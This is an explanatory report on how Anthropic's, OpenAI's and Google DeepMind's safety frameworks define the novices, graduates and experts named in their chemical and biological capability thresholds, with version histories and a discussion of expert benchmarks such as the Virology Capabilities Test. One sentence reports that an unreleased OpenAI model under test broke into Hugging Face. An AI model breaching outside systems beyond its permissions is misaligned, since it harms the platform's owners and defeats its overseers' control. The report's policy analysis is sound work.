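# How frontier AI safety frameworks define the actors behind their capability thresholds

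## What a capability threshold says and why it names an actor

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance what dangerous capabilities its future models might reach and what safeguards it intends to have in place by then. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but governments have since begun to require something similar. Anthropic (2026), in its post on version 3.0 of its policy, cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act.

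Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons often define that ability as helping someone with certain training and means do what they could not otherwise do, or could do only with much more difficulty. The person, group or state being helped is the threshold actor. A government laboratory and a student with a first degree need very different kinds of help, so a model may be dangerous in the hands of one and nearly useless to the other. If a developer changes the actor, different models will therefore meet the threshold.

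### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model exceeds a given capability level, the company brings in stricter safeguards, which are measures that keep the capability from leading to harm. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, such as a classifier, a program that reads questions and answers and blocks the ones that could help with a weapon. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Anyone who has the weights can remove most of the other protections, as Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) points out.

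To apply a threshold, the developer tests a model and formally judges whether it has reached the level described. The developer usually publishes this judgement, called a determination, in a system card, the report released with the model. What happens next depends on the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

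Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff research how a model could cause severe harm and then identify the minimum capabilities it would need to contribute to that harm. When a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, they prepare a safety case, an assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

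For example, the deployment standard for Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of "threat actors with relatively modest resources and expertise". Anthropic activated the standard for the relevant models in May 2025 and built input and output classifiers to comply with it.

OpenAI first applied its Critical level a year later, for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model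 had crossed the threshold. The company had to work out much of this response as it went. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the responses to Critical were "not yet specified".

Companies have also found capability thresholds less clear in practice than the if-then form suggests. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its pre-set capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the results were ready. In such cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. Version 3.0 of its policy then tied its obligations less closely to the thresholds. Anthropic now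 separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry, and it has committed to reporting any gap between the two.

### The parts of a threshold sentence

No company has published the following threshold. It is an invention that packs into one sentence everything such a sentence could specify:

> The model can double the chance that one person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry and $20,000 makes a known chemical weapon able to kill a thousand people, compared with that person's chance using textbooks and a search engine.

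The actor is one person. A team could divide the labour and check each other's work, so the model must make up for the missing colleagues. The actor's skill is a bachelor's degree in chemistry. Without "in chemistry", the sentence would also cover history graduates, whom the model would have to teach much more. The actor's budget is $20,000. Even this detailed sentence doesn't specify how long the person has or whether they can get into a laboratory, and anyone testing a model against it would have to settle both.

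The baseline is the tools and information that the actor is assumed to have without the model, such as textbooks and a search engine. The choice of baseline can determine the result, because a new model adds less for someone who already has last year's model.

"Double the chance" specifies how much the model must help to meet the threshold. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can achieve with the model than without it. Uplift depends on both the model and the actor, and it need not rise or fall steadily with the actor's skill. A chemist who could already make the weapon gains little from instructions. Someone with no training may also gain little, if they cannot carry out the instructions. A given model may provide the most uplift to people in between, who can follow good advice but could not have worked it out themselves.

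The weapon in the sentence is a known one, meaning that it already exists or is documented, rather than a novel one that somebody would have to design. The last part of the sentence specifies the harm, a thousand deaths. Without such a figure, the threshold would also apply to a model that helped someone make a substance able to injure a single person.

Published thresholds are mostly shorter than this and seldom give a number for any of the parts. These omissions matter in testing. If a threshold specifies only "a scientific background", one team of testers can recruit second-year undergraduates and another people with doctorates, and the two may reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both follow the text.

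Frameworks sometimes also describe the people who might steal the model, who are easily confused with the threshold actor. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The amendment did not change which people the model must not be able to help.

### Why the same uplift means different risks

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the actor contributes. For any group of possible attackers,

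expected successful attacks per year = N × s × p

where N is the number of people or programs in the group, s is the share of them who would try in a given year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model raises p from p₀ to p₁, it adds N × s × (p₁ − p₀) successful attacks a year.

Suppose that a million people have the novice's qualifications and that 1 in 100,000 of them would try each year, making ten attempts. Suppose also that one of the five state programs able to pursue the same weapon would try each year. If a model raises the chance of success by five percentage points in both groups, it adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks a year among the novices, or one every two years. Among the state programs it adds 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The same uplift therefore adds ten times as much risk among the novices.

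Testing a model provides evidence only about p. N and s are facts about the world, and the threshold reflects them only through its description of the actor. Without that description, the threshold would not distinguish between the two cases above.

Novices do not always matter more. The share who would try is the least certain number in the calculation. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, novices would make one attempt instead of ten, and the two groups would have the same expected number of successes. Differences in harm can reverse the order. If a novice's success would kill a thousand people and a state program's would kill a million, the original figures give 500 expected deaths a year from novices and 50,000 from states.

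How a threshold measures the model's help matters just as much. Suppose novices start with a 0.1% chance of success and state programs with 40%, and the model doubles both. The novices' ten attempts then yield an expected 0.01 extra successes a year and the single state attempt yields 0.4, so state programs account for forty times as much added risk as novices. If the model instead adds five percentage points to each chance, the order reverses, with 0.5 extra successes a year from novices and 0.05 from state programs.

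The formula also makes two simplifications. It treats s as fixed, though more people might try once a model makes success look likely. And it counts attacks, which is the wrong measure if a state builds a weapon to deter others and never uses it.

The actor also determines which safeguards are worth having. A classifier may be enough to stop a lone user with little training, but a state can try to steal the weights and run the model without it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had always expected strong protection against misuse by state-level actors to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions is "currently not possible". Naming a state program in a threshold therefore commits a developer to much more than naming a novice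 does, even if the expected harm is the same.

### Versions and dates

The companies have revised their frameworks often, and a revision can change the actor. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that version 2.1 added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" and that version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Readers therefore need to know which version of a framework a quotation comes from. The table lists the main versions from September 2023 on.

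| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
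| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 2026 |

OpenAI is preparing a third version of its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it "will evolve" the framework to suit more capable models and the environments in which they operate, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* said the company was already rewriting it. OpenAI was responding to the finding about Astra and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model under test. Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both date most of the existing text to 2023. That understates the extent of the 2025 revision,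 which cut four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to two, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong.

The new version does not appear to be public as of 4 December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still has sections on High and Critical capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the card's determinations that both models in the release meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

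OpenAI has published other documents in the meantime that could be mistaken for the successor. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 came before the announcement and explains how the company's practices line up with the law. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on "a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not be the same project. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November, proposes thresholds that all developers would share, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds can be defined without an actor. The April 2025 text is still the one to quote for the actors that OpenAI does name.

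## Novices and people with basic technical training

The least skilled people covered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's current thresholds have some technical training. OpenAI calls them novices, meaning people with a basic technical background relevant to biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold covers people with a basic technical background of any kind, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

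### Anthropic's wording, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* first used the term "capability thresholds" in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. In that version's main table, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covered any model that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain such weapons and then deploy them. An appendix described these actors as having "basic STEM backgrounds", funding and up to a year to invest, but "no initial specialized expertise". Anthropic would judge the model's help by comparing what they could achieve with full access to it and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

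The word "initial" means that the actors start without specialised expertise but may acquire it during the year, so a model that mainly taught them could still meet the threshold. The funding is vaguer, since Anthropic named no amount and it could be a few thousand dollars or a few million.

The appendix and the table also differed on what kind of help counted. Under the appendix, help with any one of "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon was enough. The table required help with making or obtaining a weapon and also with deploying it. A model that could help a chemistry graduate produce a weapon but not deploy it would have met the appendix's definition but not the table's. The appendix presumably took precedence, since version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which kept both wordings, presents the table as a summary of the appendix.

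In a footnote to the same definition, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Anthropic's staff may therefore have worked with a more exact definition than the public one, which was all outsiders had to check a determination against.

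Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer had the appendix. The current version, 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps the main table's description of the actor word for word but does not give the year, the funding or the condition about expertise. Over two years, Anthropic has kept the same actor but removed most of the details that made the description exact, and has narrowed the weapons to chemical and biological ones with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

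The safeguards have to stop more people than those named in the threshold. Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer argue convincingly that the model does not much increase the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". Anthropic doesn't specify their education here, so the argument would have to hold for an experienced chemist working alone as well as for a recent graduate.

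### OpenAI's wording, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set its thresholds for actors with much less training. A model reached the High level if it gave meaningfully improved assistance that enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field (e.g., introductory undergraduate biology course)" to create a CBRN threat. A separate clause at the Critical level covered a model whose assistance enabled "anyone" to create a known CBRN threat. OpenAI described help for people with basic training as "a major increase in accessibility" and wrote that help for anyone would "maximally extend accessibility".

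In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the person with basic training with "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It removed the reference to a biology course and the beta's Critical-level clause for "anyone". It kept the other two routes to Critical, in which experts develop highly dangerous novel threats or models complete the work without human intervention.

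Under the beta, a model that could guide a complete layperson to a known biological threat would have reached Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further if it still scored Critical after safeguards. Under version 2, the same model reaches High, because it could presumably also guide someone with basic technical training. OpenAI must then safeguard it before release, but the help to laypeople does not trigger the halt in development that OpenAI prescribes for Critical.

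OpenAI's new definitions of the two levels may explain the change. High now covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical covers those that create a "qualitatively new threat vector" without ready precedent. Putting a known weapon within reach of more people fits the definition of High, however many people that is. But the number can matter a great deal. If, hypothetically, a million people have the relevant background and a hundred million adults do not, a model that gives everyone the first group's chance of success multiplies the pool of possible attackers by about a hundred. Laypeople would probably succeed less often, but the beta had a way to account for the difference in numbers, which version 2 lacks.

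OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats the 2025 description of novices. It has no tier for helping people without any training. One of the examples beside the definition is information that a "non-specialist" would find hard to locate online or in manuals. "Non-specialist" is a looser term, since a historian and a physicist are both non-specialists in biology.

### What turns on "relevant"

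The two companies' current thresholds differ mainly in the word "relevant". Anthropic asks only for a basic technical background, which a software engineer with a computer science degree has. OpenAI asks for a relevant one, and an ordinary computer science degree has little to do with making a biological or chemical threat. Biology and chemistry graduates clearly qualify under both descriptions. People with training in neighbouring fields such as nursing or food technology are harder to place under OpenAI's, because the company doesn't list the relevant fields or explain how close a field has to be.

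Which fields are relevant also depends on which weapons the threshold covers. The 2023 beta covered nuclear and radiological threats, for which physics is relevant. In April 2025, OpenAI moved those threats to a research category outside its main thresholds. Physicists had clearly counted before, at least for nuclear threats, but it became unclear whether they still did, even though the definition kept the word "relevant".

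Anthropic's wording, "basic technical backgrounds", does not specify a field, so it covers a more mixed group than a threshold that requires relevant training. The mixture can affect what a test finds, because testers could satisfy the wording by recruiting only biology graduates or by recruiting STEM graduates at random. Suppose that one STEM graduate in five has studied biology, and that a model raises the success rate on some harmless laboratory task from 10% to 30% among those graduates but does nothing for the rest. Testers who recruit only biology graduates will measure a gain of 20 percentage points. Testers who recruit STEM graduates at random will measure an average gain of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which a small study could easily miss.

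Anthropic doesn't settle whether a model that helps only biology graduates has met its threshold. One can argue that it has, because biology graduates are individuals with basic technical backgrounds. One can also argue that the threshold describes people with such backgrounds as a group.

OpenAI's wording has a similar problem even though it includes "relevant". Taken literally, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" means that the model must be able to help every such person, including the least able. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, which would be a hundred people or all of them if there were a million novices.

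### What counts as basic

Anthropic gives the undergraduate degree only as an example, so people with other training can qualify if they resemble a graduate in the relevant respect. Anthropic does not say what that respect is. A self-taught programmer should count if it is the ability to follow technical instructions, but not if it is some knowledge of science. In the latter case, a school-leaver who has spent three years in a chemistry laboratory may qualify.

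OpenAI's old example was an introductory biology course, which lasts a term or two, far less than the three or four years an undergraduate degree usually takes. OpenAI has given no example since April 2025, so a tester could recruit people at either level and defend the choice as "basic".

A threshold defined by a less skilled actor is usually less cautious. A model has to do more to help someone who has taken a single course than to help a graduate, so a threshold based on the beginner will tend to apply only to later, more capable models. A threshold that mentions graduates but not laypeople can still cover the danger from laypeople. A model that can help a layperson make a weapon from start to finish can almost certainly do the same for a graduate, and would already have met the threshold.

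### Laboratory practice

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies whether the actor has ever worked in a laboratory. A chemistry degree normally includes many hours of practical classes and a mathematics degree includes none, yet both are undergraduate STEM degrees. Those classes teach some tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a task and seldom write down. A graduate who has that knowledge may need only information from the model, while one who lacks it also needs coaching, which requires the model to detect mistakes that the graduate may not know how to describe.

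OpenAI treats practical help as something a model can provide. In the beta, it listed tacit knowledge among the kinds of assistance that could help experts, and in version 2 it included "assistance with laboratory work" in its description of biological and chemical capabilities. Those passages describe what the model contributes, and OpenAI leaves testers to decide how much practical skill the novice brings.

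OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier", though not an absolute one. The High threshold requires that the model's assistance enable novices to create a threat. On a strict reading, hardly any model would qualify, because even perfect advice would not enable a novice without a laboratory to create one. Good advice may be enough if testers assume that the novice has access.

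The examples in the governance framework favour the more lenient reading. OpenAI looks for accurate, detailed information similar to what an expert would provide in conversation, and for help that leads to successful troubleshooting. A model could provide both without anyone completing the work in a laboratory. Anthropic's old appendix came closer to an answer, because a person with funding and a year might be able to arrange access, but Anthropic did not write that testers should assume it.

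### Five test cases

The table applies four definitions to five people. The physics graduate has studied no biology or chemistry since school. The technician learned the job in a biology laboratory and has no degree. The biology student is in their first year and has finished an introductory course. The software engineer has a degree in computer science. The last person has no scientific or technical training.

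| Person | Anthropic, main table, October 2024 to version 3.4 | Anthropic, appendix, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | OpenAI, High, December 2023 | OpenAI, High, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics graduate | Included | Included | Included for nuclear threats, otherwise open | Open |
| Laboratory technician without a degree | Open | Open | Included | Included |
| First-year biology student | Open | Open | Included | Open |
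| Software engineer | Included | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Person with no science | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, but included at Critical | Excluded |

Under the current definitions, one company includes the software engineer and the other doesn't, while both treat the person with no science background the same way. Whether the other three are included depends on how someone interprets one or both companies' definitions.

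The technician is the hardest of the five to classify. This person may well be the most useful of them in a laboratory, and clearly fits OpenAI's wording. The technician also has a technical background in the everyday sense, but Anthropic's only example is a degree, and a tester who treated the degree as a minimum would exclude the technician. Under the old appendix, several years of laboratory work might also have counted as "specialized expertise", which would have made the technician too skilled for the definition, even if perhaps not educated enough to match the example in the table.

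OpenAI's definition became harder to apply to this student when the company removed its example. In 2023 the student clearly qualified, having taken the course that OpenAI named. The 2025 wording requires a "background", and people can reasonably disagree about whether one course amounts to that. The student has started the qualification in Anthropic's example but has not earned it.

A physics degree teaches careful measurement and usually some laboratory work, which could help a physicist with an unfamiliar experiment. Whether that makes the degree "relevant" to biological or chemical threats is a matter of judgement.

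Public descriptions of the OpenAI threshold often blur these distinctions. Fortune (2025) described the company's concern about "novice uplift" as a risk from people "with little to no scientific expertise". That wording includes people with no expertise (the last row), whom OpenAI had removed from its thresholds two months earlier. In its own post on biology that June, OpenAI wrote of "people with minimal expertise", which is closer to the definition but doesn't say that the expertise must be relevant.

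### Have developers converged on a "non-expert"?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, sees an "emerging consensus" among developers on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biological threats. The threshold is whether a model can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy such threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (12 May 2025) describes the companies' own biological thresholds as "slight variations" on this one.

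There is something to this. All six companies had a threshold for help to people other than leading specialists or state laboratories, and most of them described those people by their lack of skill. But the wordings that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces in an appendix differ by more than slight variations:

- Amazon's actor is a "non-subject matter expert", a term that would cover a physicist with a doctorate.
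- Meta refers to small cells of "low or moderate skill actors", so its group reaches further up the scale than a beginner.
- Microsoft treats someone with a STEM education as "medium-skilled" and has a separate clause for a "low-skilled actor" at its highest level.
- Google DeepMind's actor is "low-resourced", which describes means and leaves skill open. An expert biologist with no money would fit.

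A STEM graduate is at the bottom of Anthropic's skill scale but in the middle of Microsoft's. Microsoft also distinguished between people with some education and people with little skill, much as OpenAI had done until the month before. A finding that a model "helps low-skilled actors" therefore means something different at Anthropic than at Microsoft.

The Frontier Model Forum's narrower claim in the same brief holds up better. It wrote that there is "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. It acknowledged that some thresholds distinguish between people with no scientific background, those with a general STEM background and those with an advanced biology degree. It also cautioned that information alone may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles, such as lack of access to a wet laboratory, where people handle biological or chemical materials.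 It therefore advised developers to use the common threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

Even as a starting point for further assessment, "limited scientific expertise" could mislead a developer who used it to recruit participants, because it includes people with no scientific training. If a model failed to help such people, the developer would still not know whether it could help the graduates in Anthropic's threshold or the novices in OpenAI's.

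## What "expert" means

OpenAI explains in brackets whom it means by a "novice" but gives no such explanation beside "expert". Experts have been among the actors in its thresholds since 2023 and now appear in its highest threshold for biological and chemical threats. "Expert" could describe someone who has just finished a doctorate or one of the ten people who know a subject best, and a model would have to do very different amounts of work for each.

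### OpenAI's expert clauses

In the beta of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) mentioned experts in three of its four risk levels. A model reached Medium if it made "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" better able to create a known threat, High if it enabled "an expert to develop a novel threat vector", and Critical if the new threat was also "highly dangerous". OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous threat was one comparable to a new Class A agent, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention category that OpenAI associates with high mortality and easy transmission. OpenAI could release a model that scored Medium with safeguards in place. If the model still scored High, OpenAI could continue developing it but not release it, and if it scored Critical, OpenAI could do neither.

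In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the Critical clause, almost word for word. A model now reaches that level if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". The company dropped Low and Medium because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. It also removed the mention of experts from High, so a model that helps an expert develop a new but weak threat no longer reaches High for that alone. In 2023, OpenAI had called such a threat "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". Most models that can give that help would probably still reach High by helping novices with known threats, but a model built for specialists might not.

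The deleted Medium clause described the expert in more detail than the surviving Critical clause, which doesn't specify a field. "Existing" meant the person was an expert before using the model. "CBRN-related advanced fields" gave a range of subjects but didn't require the expert's field to match the weapon, so a nuclear physicist would have counted even for a biological threat.

OpenAI also explained why it ranked help to experts as only Medium: "risk is limited as experts already have significant domain expertise and reputation". Reputation presumably mattered because people with careers have something to lose. This reasoning applies much better to a professor than to a recent graduate looking for work.

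The two current thresholds also differ slightly in wording. High requires help for "anyone" with the novice's background, but Critical requires help for "an expert". Read literally, helping one expert could satisfy this requirement, even if that expert needed the least help.

### Four ways to be an expert

A doctorate is the easiest qualification to check, so it appeals to people recruiting participants for a test. It shows that someone has completed original research, but that research may be old or on a different subject from the test. For example, a computational biologist with a new doctorate on the evolution of viruses may never have grown a virus.

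Expertise can also be measured by years of practice in the exact field. By that measure, a technician with no doctorate who has looked after a virology group's cell cultures for twenty years is more expert than a bacteriologist with a doctorate and two decades in laboratories who moved to virology last spring.

People also call someone an expert for hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge. This skill usually comes with experience in a field, but not always. A researcher who has spent a whole career designing experiments for other people to carry out may be unable to fix one that goes wrong in the lab.

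Finally, an expert can be one of the few best people in the world in a field. The head of a famous institute may have that standing without having handled a pipette for fifteen years, while the technician, who could teach the institute's students a great deal, is unknown outside the building. Anthropic means this kind of expert when it refers to "world-leading specialists"; the early expert level in Google DeepMind's framework used the broader word "expert".

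OpenAI does not settle on one of the four. The beta listed tacit knowledge among the things a model might supply to existing experts, so those experts must have lacked some of it. The remark about reputation suggests that an expert has an established career. Version 2 describes more fully the specialists OpenAI may consult about its evidence, who have "deep expertise in domains of relevant risks", but they are advisers, not the actors in its thresholds.

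The definition of "expert" affects when a model reaches Critical. As with novices, the less skilled the actor, the more capable the model has to be. A weaker model might be enough for one of the world's best specialists. But if that specialist could already do the work alone, the model would not be enabling anything, even if it saved a lot of time. The most cautious reading of "expert" is therefore someone just short of being able to do the work alone, which can't be determined from a degree or years of experience.

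### The Virology Capabilities Test

Evaluators have had to decide what "expert" means in order to recruit experts. The best-known comparison of models with experts is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of April 2025. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) attributes the test to researchers at SecureBio (which works on preventing pandemics), the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

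SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that its team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and just under six years on average. This defines experts by practice, and not very strictly, since a second-year doctoral student could qualify. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

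For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions on methods they had named as areas of expertise, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and placed in the 81st percentile of the experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and placed in the 75th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

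Surprisingly, working virologists miss nearly four out of five questions about their own methods. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at finding their field's consensus, while models are good at it because their training text is full of it. That may well be right, but laboratories may also do some things differently, so that a respectable answer from one of them counts as a mistake. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key. On either explanation, a low score doesn't show that a virologist is bad at virology, so it is hard to infer a model's level of skill from its lead over that virologist.

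Companies soon began to cite the test, but they did so inconsistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three model reports and found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report left out the human baseline, which the o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports included. Without that baseline, readers could not tell whether Google's model had beaten the experts. The Gemini and o3 reports also used an early version of the VCT with slightly different questions.

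The VCT and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench were both meant to capture tacit knowledge. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model, OpenAI describes TroubleshootingBench as a test of whether models can find and fix errors in protocols that "rely on tacit knowledge". Both can test knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down, such as what a failing culture looks like, but not anything that an expert could not put into an answer, such as a steady hand.

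### Expert comparisons since 2025

SecureBio followed the VCT with private tests of molecular biology, human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge, which *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists among its 2025 work. The last of these, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that "only a handful of specialists in the world" have, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. World-Class Bio therefore identifies experts by their standing in the field instead of their practice.

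GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had done. It scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio calls the people it compared with the models "PhD-level experts", a looser description than the one it gave for the virologists. On a test of scattered specialist knowledge, a model can also outscore every individual through breadth alone, because nobody specialises in all the topics. Showing that a model outperforms specialists in their own fields would require each specialist to answer only questions on their own topic, as the virologists did.

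Test settings can also affect scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on World-Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not.

Refusals can make a larger difference. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but declines fewer questions. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, Infobae gives these results:

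| Model | Questions refused | Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

OpenAI had not trained Rosalind on anything further, so the 15-point gap presumably reflects differences in which questions each version refused. An evaluator who compared experts with the version that refused more would underestimate the model's knowledge. Other developers' models have the same problem. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests.

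### From beating experts to helping them

A model that beats experts on a test does not necessarily make experts more capable. The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. The questions resemble the problems that hold experts up in their own work.
2. The model gets right some questions that the expert would get wrong.
3. The expert can put the problem to the model and tell good advice from bad.
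4. Better advice leads to better results in the laboratory.

The VCT supports the resemblance well, since virologists wrote the questions from experience and the team removed those that a search could answer. It also gives good evidence that models know things that experts don't, even within the experts' specialties. How much an expert gains from this depends on how well they judge when to trust the model. Suppose an expert gets 22 questions in 100 right and a model gets 44, close to the figures for the virologists and o3, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right on about 0.44 × 78 = 34 of the questions that the expert misses, and wrong on about 0.56 × 22 = 12 of those that the expert gets right.

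An expert stays at 22 by ignoring the model, reaches 44 by always deferring to it, and would reach 56 (22 + 34) by always recognising the better answer. The real gain is probably smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone and the expert's mistakes will overlap with the model's. Still, much of the benefit goes to people who can judge the advice, which is part of what makes someone an expert.

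The usual objection is that good advice doesn't necessarily produce results. The VCT measures answers, but laboratory work also takes time, equipment, materials and manual skill, so a virologist who knows exactly why an experiment failed may still fail the next time.

A fair reply draws on how virologists already work. When an experiment fails, they show a colleague the images and their notes and ask what to try next. SecureBio designed the VCT to reproduce that conversation. If a colleague's answer helps, an equally good answer from a model should help too, even though neither does the pipetting. But a colleague can also ask questions, come to the bench and notice a mistake that the virologist never thought to mention. The comparison therefore makes some uplift likely but is little help in estimating how much.

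Experts' own accounts of whether models help them are mixed. After the test, SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. This evidence is informal and dates from early 2025 or before, so habits may have changed. When SecureBio's own specialists tried GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off, they reported "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, though a person still had to contribute because the model's judgement was limited. Their assessment is weaker evidence than a trial comparing experts with and without a model. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, wrote in February 2026 that how test scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

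SecureBio also answers the objection that a person needs expertise just to ask such detailed questions. It partly agrees, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck. The objection mainly concerns novices, since experts can already ask these questions.

### Testing for novel threats

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires more than uplift, because the expert must be able to develop a new and dangerous threat. The Virology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, so a model could excel at troubleshooting them without producing useful ideas about anything new.

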